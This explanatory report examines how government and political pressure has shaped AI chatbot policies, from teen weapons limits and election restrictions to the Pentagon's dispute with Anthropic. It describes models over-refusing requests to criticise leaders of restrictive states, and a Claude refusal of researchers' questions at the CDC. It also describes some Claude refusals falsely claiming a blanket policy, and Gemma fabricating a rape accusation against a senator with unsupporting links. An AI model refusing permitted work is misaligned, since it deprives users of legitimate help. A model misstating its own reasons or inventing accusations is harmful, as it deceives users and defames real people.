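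For adults as well as teens, ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the rule applies "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking", even if the facts are available elsewhere online. Since people can still find those facts, the rule is presumably meant to avoid feeding a fixation on attacks. Historians and reporters will also lose some help.

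Possible triggers for OpenAI's October limits include the wrongful-death suit, Altman's apology, and two factors mentioned in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*: growing scrutiny and the Common Sense Media findings. British Columbia's lawsuit, filed less than six weeks before the limits, fits their content best. The province had attacked a Model Spec rule telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" when a user's purpose is unclear, and the limits drop that assumption for teenagers who ask about weapons. But OpenAI may well have been working on them before the suit. No law required the limits, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a finding of its own before introducing them. The lawsuit is also hard to separate from political pressure, because the plaintiff is a government that wants changes to the product.

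The limits for teenagers might not have affected the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who was 18 at the time of the shooting and may have been 17 when OpenAI banned the first account. The new power to end chats that dwell on violence covers all ages and fits that case more closely.

The teenage limits also depend on OpenAI's guess at a user's age. Common Sense Media tested this in September on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending roughly 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and locker combinations over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged that it was talking to a 13-year-old, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen mode. The stronger system OpenAI announced in October keeps checking for new signals, but the company gave no figures for how many users the system misclassifies.

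## Has official pressure changed what chatbots say about politics?

Officials who pressure a company over weapons or fake nudes can point to victims, but those who complain about political answers are often objecting to how a chatbot described them or their own leader. It is also harder to tell whether complaints about political answers worked. Google withdrew one model within days of a senator's letter, but in the other cases the companies also had other reasons to act, or nobody saved enough earlier answers to show a change.

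### Gemini and Narendra Modi

In February 2024 the Indian journalist Arnab Ray posted screenshots of Google's chatbot Gemini answering a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that people had accused Modi of policies that some experts considered fascist. The South China Morning Post reported that Gemini didn't give similar answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's deputy IT minister, said the answer about Modi broke the country's IT rules.

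Google said it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and warned that Gemini could be unreliable on politics and current events. Chandrasekhar later said Google had also apologised in reply to a government notice, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query*. The claim that Google apologised relies on his account.

On 1 March the Indian government told technology companies to get its approval before offering untested or unreliable AI models in the country. After investors and startup founders objected, it said the rule applied only to "significant" companies. On 12 March, Google announced in *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024) that it had begun to restrict which election questions Gemini would answer, "out of an abundance of caution". Gemini answered questions about parties, candidates and politicians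 with a fixed message suggesting Google Search, although TechCrunch sometimes got an answer by misspelling the question.

Google had announced the limits before the dispute began, although they look like a concession to a government complaint. According to Reuters' *Alphabet to limit election queries Bard and AI-based search can answer* (2023), the company said in December 2023 that it would restrict election answers from Bard, as Gemini was then called, by early 2024. The restrictions applied to every country with an approaching election and were already in effect in the United States when they reached India.

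India's complaint therefore can't have caused the policy, though it may have affected how quickly or broadly Google applied it there. The February fix is more likely to have been a response to the minister, but Ray's screenshots had also gone viral, and Google had its own reason to fix a chatbot that treated three leaders differently. It had just suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people because of historical inaccuracies.

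### What Gemini will answer now

Google kept the limits after the 2024 elections. Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) still found politics among Gemini's forbidden topics in March 2025.

By the autumn of 2026 Google had largely reversed the policy. Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced that the Gemini app would direct people to polling places, registration deadlines and live results. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, compared the companies' rules and concluded that Gemini could now answer election questions, but they didn't test it. When TheWrap tested it on 28 October, Gemini correctly named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 presidential election and gave the vote totals (*Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, 2026). It had refused to answer that question for WIRED in June 2024.

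Nobody seems to have published a recent retest of the Modi question. The nearest evidence is a June 2026 Washington Post analysis, which found that Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides of political debates, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). That suggests Gemini now discusses politics, but it doesn't show how Gemini describes a sitting prime minister.

Google's search products were more evasive. On the day of TheWrap's test, Google Search's conversational AI Mode referred users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission instead of naming Biden. Eleven days earlier, Trump had boasted at a rally that Google was now courting him.

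Despite the timing, the details suggest a fault. Ars Technica found that AI Mode also failed to name the winners of the 2012 and 2024 elections. A rule meant to please Trump would probably not have hidden his own victory in 2024. AI Mode answered more directly through connections from Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada, and sometimes answered correctly when asked again. Google said on 29 October that it had found the problem and was working on a fix, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'*.

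The Independent found that Google's search page gave no AI summary for a query about whether Trump was in cognitive decline, but did give one for the same query about Biden. Google replied that its summaries don't appear for every search. The difference could come from a political rule or from an automatic filter that reacts to how much people are writing about a subject. One pair of searches isn't enough to tell which, and Google hasn't explained.

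### Missouri's complaint about a ranking

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five US presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey called the answers factually wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives.

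Bailey threatened to treat the rankings as a deceptive business practice and demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* said this demand could cover nearly everything a company writes about training a model, and that Bailey sent no letter to xAI, whose Grok chatbot had just been calling itself "MechaHitler".

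Two First Amendment scholars told Platformer that the companies were on solid legal ground, because officials may not use the threat of enforcement to suppress speech they couldn't ban directly. Bailey himself had helped bring a case accusing the Biden administration of pressuring social networks in this way.

No public evidence shows that any of the four companies changed an answer, a policy or a model because of the letters. Bailey has since left office, and *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, reports that no lawsuit followed. FIRE thought the threat had "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers, but gave no example of a revision. Platformer's examples of companies giving in to pressure, such as Meta ending its fact-checking of political speech, involve social networks, not chatbots.

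The same model may rank presidents differently each time someone asks, so even a few saved answers from before July 2025 wouldn't be enough to detect an unannounced change. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or didn't respond.

### Gemma and the senator

Google acted much faster on a complaint from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. In late October 2025 she wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma, a family of small models that developers can download. When asked whether Blackburn had ever faced a rape accusation, Gemma had invented one and given links that didn't support it. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its public website for trying out models, and said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions.

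The complaint very probably caused the withdrawal, since Google acted almost immediately and on the product she had named. But Google's motive may have been legal as much as political, because a conservative activist, Robby Starbuck, had sued the company that month over similar fabrications.

Blackburn called the answer defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. But Gemma had made up a crime rather than expressed an opinion about her, and a company has good reason to stop such fabrications no matter who complains. The remedy was also narrow, since Google kept Gemma available to developers and it could still produce the same falsehood elsewhere.

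### The "woke AI" order and the bias tests

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the Missouri letters, Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". A truth-seeking model gives accurate answers and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. An ideologically neutral model doesn't favour doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion, and its developer doesn't deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

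The order covers only what the government buys, so companies can still sell the public a model that breaks both principles. But training a separate model for federal customers is expensive, so a company might prefer to adjust the one it sells to everybody.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts. Sellers must supply documents such as a usage policy and a model description, and give federal staff a way to report bad answers. If a seller doesn't correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for shutting the system down. The guidance relies mainly on documents and doesn't set a passing score on a bias test.

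OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias that autumn. OpenAI's October test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from different political positions. A grading model marked answers down for faults such as stating personal opinions, covering one side more fully or amplifying a user's charged language. Prem and Kshirsagar report that, by this measure, the GPT-5 models were 30 per cent less biased than earlier ones.

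In November Anthropic tested whether models give equally good help to both sides of political debates. It gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it, and had Claude compare the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent, against 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4 and 89 for GPT-5. Anthropic's own model didn't come first, which counts in the company's favour, but the company wrote the prompts and used its own model as the grader.

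OpenAI and Anthropic had a financial reason to look neutral. Each won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in the month of the order, as did Google and xAI. But the timing alone doesn't show that the order caused the tests, because both companies began working on neutrality earlier. OpenAI added a section called "Seek the truth together" to its Model Spec in February 2025, and Anthropic says it has trained its models to be even-handed since early 2024.

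These dates mean the order didn't prompt the work, but other political pressure could have. By February 2025 Trump was back in office and Republicans had complained about biased chatbots for years, so OpenAI may have anticipated the demand. Both companies also want customers of every political view. The order may still have influenced when they published the tests and how prominently. Showing that would require internal documents, or evidence of a change aimed at the order's particular targets, such as answers about diversity programmes.

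It's also unclear how much the answers changed. Eight months after OpenAI reported its 30 per cent improvement, the Washington Post's analysis found that ChatGPT overwhelmingly presented left-leaning arguments. Both can be true, since a model can stop volunteering opinions and still present arguments mostly from one side. The tests may also have made companies more willing to let their chatbots discuss politics. Prem and Kshirsagar suggest that companies now let them answer more election questions partly because they think they have worked out how to be neutral.

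Other official demands arrived at the same time. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, urged technology companies to do more against deceptive election content, according to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026). A company that tightened its election rules that spring could have been responding to Warner, and one that revised its political answers could have been responding to the White House.

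Federal pressure then spread beyond government purchases. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement saying that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its AI system towards undisclosed ideological goals, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). This resembles Bailey's legal theory but would apply nationwide. The FTC (2026) presented the proposal partly as a defence against state interference, and said Colorado's AI law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' answers.

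In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) objected that all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical. He thought a study that Meta's Oversight Board published the same month had found a more serious problem.

### Which leaders will models criticise?

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes an experiment that the Oversight Board ran in March 2026 on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board rules on disputes about what people may post on Meta's platforms. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta doesn't control, and had no role in the study, which included one of Meta's models.

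The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place it named four targets, such as the head of government or the ruling party. It then made seven requests about each target:

- Two asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
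- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support or deserved protest.
- Two asked for a justification of violence against the target or a limerick depicting it.

The Board sent each request to each model five times and received 13,524 of a possible 14,000 answers. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address.

The models refused to write critical flyers and limericks in 34 per cent of cases for the restrictive places and 14 per cent for the permissive ones. For China the figure was 45 per cent. Refusal rates didn't differ significantly between the two groups for opinions (41 per cent in both) or for violent content (92 and 94 per cent). Some models accounted for most of the gap, as these figures for eight of the ten show.

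| Model | Refused criticism: permissive places | Refused criticism: restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five protest flyers against Trump that the Board requested, and all five against King Charles III. It wrote none against China's Xi Jinping, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Some of its refusals falsely stated that it never made such material about any political leader.

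The Board tested the models through cloud services with the extra safety filters switched off, so people using the companies' own apps may get different answers. The experiment also had no earlier round for comparison, so it can show that models treat leaders differently but not that pressure caused the difference.

### Deliberate rules, local law or censored text

The Board said it couldn't determine the cause. Its data do make some explanations more plausible than others.

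| Explanation | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company deliberately protects certain leaders | Both models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, always advised against protesting Chinese authorities | Gemini 3 Pro refused often and Gemini 3 Flash never, though Google makes both |
| The model follows local law | Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy | The requests came from Australia, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer against Turkey's president |
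| Censorship shaped the training text | Models can describe a government differently in different languages | The Board asked only in English, and several models that refused to write flyers judged the same governments harshly |
| The model is too cautious about users' safety | 57% of answers advising against protest in restrictive places mentioned risk, against 12% in permissive ones | Models are unreliable guides to the causes of their own answers |

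The best evidence for the third explanation comes from a separate study that American academics published in Nature in May 2026. They asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. According to Tang (2026), *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, it replied in English that people don't generally consider China one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on how you define democracy. A government that fills a language's websites with its own views can influence a model this way without contacting the company that trains it.

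But absorbed propaganda doesn't explain the Board's results well. When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a favourable opinion of Chinese authorities in only one of its 31 clear answers, yet it wouldn't write a flyer against Xi. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable in all 60 of its answers about China. For DeepSeek, deliberate rules or Chinese law seem the most likely explanation.

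The legal explanation does not fit Taiwan, which protects free speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with China's territorial claims as sensitive.

For the American models, the most plausible explanation is a combination of ordinary training text and excessive caution. News stories and human rights reports link criticism of certain rulers with prison and violence. Later training, which teaches a model to avoid contributing to harm, could then lead it to refuse requests for such criticism, even when the person asking is in Australia and in no danger. The Board leans towards a similar explanation and suspects that later training has the stronger effect. Board member Nicolas Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, thinks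 inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the results without deliberate censorship.

Researchers could test part of this account on Llama, because Meta has released versions from before and after the later training. If only the version with that training refuses to write the flyers, the training is the likely cause.

Closed models are harder to study, so the Board asked companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer. Without this disclosure, users can't distinguish a model's misplaced caution from a rule a government requested. The Nature study found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' answers, but the researchers expected governments to try.

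## When have companies refused to change their rules, or loosened them?

The US government's best-documented demand about an AI company's rules in 2026 was to loosen them. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits on military use but kept two, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal and defence business.

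### What the Pentagon asked for

Much of the history is undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin set it out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the public one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved.

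These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. The Pentagon had not treated the bans as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it the July 2025 defence contract.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Although Anthropic became known for refusing, it agreed under this pressure to drop most of the restrictions. The talks later collapsed, and those concessions may never have taken effect.

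In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

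Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received the designation as of September.

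### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders answer to the public for how the country fights, and a supplier doesn't. Joel Thayer, a lawyer whose think tank filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the resulting cases, accepted that a company may criticise officials and decline their business. But he said it can't expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", according to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.

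Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, described a practical version of this worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander might then have to wait for the company's permission during an operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that government lawyers also argued that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware.

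Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two bans on different grounds. He argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

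Amodei objected that gaps in the law allow mass surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of each person's life, across a whole population. A promise to obey the law therefore wouldn't rule out what Amodei feared. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also told the court that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from this kind of surveillance.

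The accountability argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, which Anthropic says it never wanted. It is weaker against limits the buyer knows about before signing, because the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Officials can also challenge his point about weapons, because the military has its own testing rules for autonomous systems and they can argue that judging readiness is their job. The surveillance argument is harder for them to answer, because until Congress changes the law, "all lawful uses" could include analysing purchased data about millions of Americans.

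Michael has since described a wider disagreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would go well beyond the two bans in the court record, and Amodei had said Claude was already doing operational planning for the department.

### Two courts and two laws

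Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case about the older law and the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the government's actions, which she said appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic (Tillman, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*). The government appealed on 2 April, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused that appeal to wait for the other case.

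Lin went further in her final ruling on 27 August, holding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had imposed the penalties without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to boycott the company.

Her evidence on motive came mostly from the government's own files. The entire official rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties. In it, he attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Two days after signing it, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government's explanation also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the company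 has no access to models once the Pentagon has installed them. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for criticising the government, but it leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The case in Washington turned out differently, mainly because the second law has a broader definition of a supply-chain risk.

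| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: the judge set aside the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it | 25 September: the court upheld the designation by two votes to one |
| Latest known position | The Ninth Circuit appeal over the March order was still open in October | Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government had opposed this |

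The wording in the table comes from Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In April, the Washington judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered it, saying they were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during an active military conflict. In September, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". It held that the question under the 2018 act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

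The majority asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin described what seems to be the same refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a minor problem. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it on a fix. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act, too, required malicious intent.

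Under the majority's reading, any company that trains its model to refuse something the Pentagon considers necessary might count as a supply-chain risk for that refusal alone. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written by lawyers in the National Law Review, suggests the ruling could turn a power traditionally aimed at hostile suppliers against domestic ones. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar point when it asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

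On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing that it raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

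For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic has kept both of its own bans. It told Lin that if the government's penalties were fully restored, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. Few companies could risk losing that much by refusing, and Anthropic had many other customers.

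### OpenAI accepts the clause, then amends it

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) nevertheless says the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It says OpenAI won't allow use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

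The claim has some merit. Anthropic's bans relied only on the customer's promises, whereas OpenAI kept some means of enforcing its own. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, not on equipment in the field. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and its security-cleared staff help with the work. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal doesn't allow.

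But the contract wording OpenAI published on 28 February was weaker than its three bans. The Pentagon agreed not to let the system independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause doesn't apply where no rule requires it. On surveillance, the wording ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could still allow monitoring with some constraints. It also didn't mention data the government buys, which was Amodei's main example of a gap in the law.

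Criticism followed over the weekend, including from inside the company. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance using AI. On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced two additions. One bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The other states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

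Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same wording, along with Sam Altman's admission that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Public criticism very probably caused the change, since OpenAI made the additions within three days of signing and the main one addressed the gap that critics had been discussing. OpenAI presented the additions as making a shared principle explicit.

It is less clear how much protection the additions give. Because they use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", they may not cover information about Americans that a system gathers while doing something else. They also refer to applicable laws, so government lawyers could argue that they don't forbid monitoring the law already permits. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled messaging that week raised more doubts about how far it would go for the government. OpenAI says the contract ties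 the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change, but the published extracts show this clearly only for the directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite by date.

OpenAI kept its three bans when it won the contract, but it accepted a general clause that its rival Anthropic had refused. It narrowed that clause after the public objected. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked officials to offer the same terms to every AI company.

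### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risk of catastrophe from its most powerful models. The new version dropped a commitment, in place since 2023, to pause training more powerful models if Anthropic's safety measures weren't good enough for them. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

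Anthropic said the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. The content of the policy supports this, because the pause commitment concerned which models Anthropic would train in future, while Hegseth was demanding freedom to use existing ones. Dropping the commitment gave him nothing he had asked for. Rewriting such a policy also takes longer than the few hours that had passed since the ultimatum.

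But Anthropic itself cited the political climate as part of the background, saying that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. The company had made its promise hoping that rivals and eventually lawmakers would adopt similar rules. Without them, keeping the promise could mean falling behind for no benefit. The government's lack of interest in such rules made a voluntary one harder to keep, though this was not political pressure in the form of an order or a threat.

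Critics objected that Anthropic had given up its most distinctive safeguard just as it would have started to matter. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time magazine the change showed that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping pace with the models. He also worried that without a fixed stopping point, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

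Anthropic therefore held firm on two limits on a customer in the same week that it abandoned a limit on itself. Abandoning that limit didn't directly change what Claude would do for any user, so it counts as loosening only in a broad sense.

### A usage policy edited in both directions

Anthropic changed its public usage policy again on 12 November 2026. It eased one rule on election campaigning but kept the ban on deceptive automated calls to voters. It also added a rule on dangerous equipment.

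The timing is weak evidence of the cause. The looser campaigning rule came too late to help anyone in the midterm elections on 3 November, and a candidate or party pressing for it would have wanted it sooner. The demand more likely came from businesses that do ordinary political work. Neither change should count as a response to political pressure without evidence that an official asked for it.

### Which way pressure pushes

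Whether political pressure makes assistants stricter or looser depends on who is pressing and what they want. In February the Trump administration demanded fewer limits on its own use of Claude. In June it used the export-control order to cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 because it considered the safeguards too weak. Both demands gave the government more control over a powerful tool. Officials tend to want looser rules for themselves and stricter ones for people they distrust, while the public critics of OpenAI's contract wanted stricter rules for the government.

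The public record probably also exaggerates how often pressure leads to tightening. A company that blocks weapons questions or fake nudes has reason to announce it, and users notice the refusals. When a company loosens its rules for a government, the change is usually in a contract that outsiders can't read. Anthropic's early concessions became public through a lawsuit, and OpenAI published its contract wording during a public dispute. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, some of them may have accepted "any lawful use" without anyone outside the talks noticing.

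## Why do companies tighten, and how can pressure be told from other causes?

A company under pressure weighs what it would lose by ignoring a demand against what it would lose by meeting it. Officials can make ignoring a demand more damaging. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including appeals to civic duty, withdrawn benefits, threatened investigations and public criticism.

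### Orders, fines, contracts and reputation

A binding order leaves a company almost no choice about whether to comply, but the company may still choose how. Its response can go further than the order requires, as when Anthropic shut Americans out of Fable 5 because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

A company can weigh the threat of a fine or a new law by how likely it is and how much it would cost. Suppose a company with £2 billion in annual revenue faces a maximum fine of 10 per cent, or £200 million, and its lawyers put the chance of that fine at 5 per cent. The expected cost is £10 million, so a change that removes the risk is worth making if it loses less than £10 million in sales, even though the regulator would probably never impose the fine.

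An investigation is also a burden in itself. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, sued the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026), it argued that the agency had made burdensome demands for information with no basis in statute and had discouraged advertisers from using its ratings. A company facing such demands may give in just to end the inquiry, whether or not it has broken any law.

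Public contracts give officials leverage that grows with the government's share of a company's sales. A start-up that depends on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon than Anthropic did. This leverage is also hard to challenge, because governments are normally free to choose their suppliers. The Trump administration presents its rules on political bias as a neutral standard for contractors. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review that refusing funds over answers officials dislike "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning".

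Concern for its reputation can lead a company to act without any official taking part, as when critics got OpenAI to amend its Pentagon contract within days. A company can also benefit from the reputation it gains by refusing a government demand. *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms*, an article from the American think tank AEI, describes a poll in which 77 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the government pressing technology companies for unrestricted access that it could use for mass surveillance. But it's easy to tell a pollster that you're concerned, and the poll doesn't show that anyone switched assistants.

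### Restraint meant to forestall a law

Companies also tighten their rules in the hope of avoiding stricter ones. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this behaviour and tests it on polluters. In the model, the public would gain from regulation but must spend money organising and lobbying for it. If companies voluntarily restrain themselves enough beforehand, a law would add too little to make a campaign worthwhile.

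Suppose, using invented numbers, that parents value a strict chatbot law at 100 points and would have to give up 40 to run a campaign certain to win it. If the company does nothing, campaigning leaves parents 60 points ahead, so they campaign. If the company adopts safeguards worth 61 points to them, the law would add only 39, less than the 40 they would give up, so they don't campaign. Parents end up with 61 points, one more than campaigning would have given them, and the company avoids the strictest part of the law.

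In this model, the company deters the public by making it better off, whereas businesses usually deter competitors by worsening their prospects.

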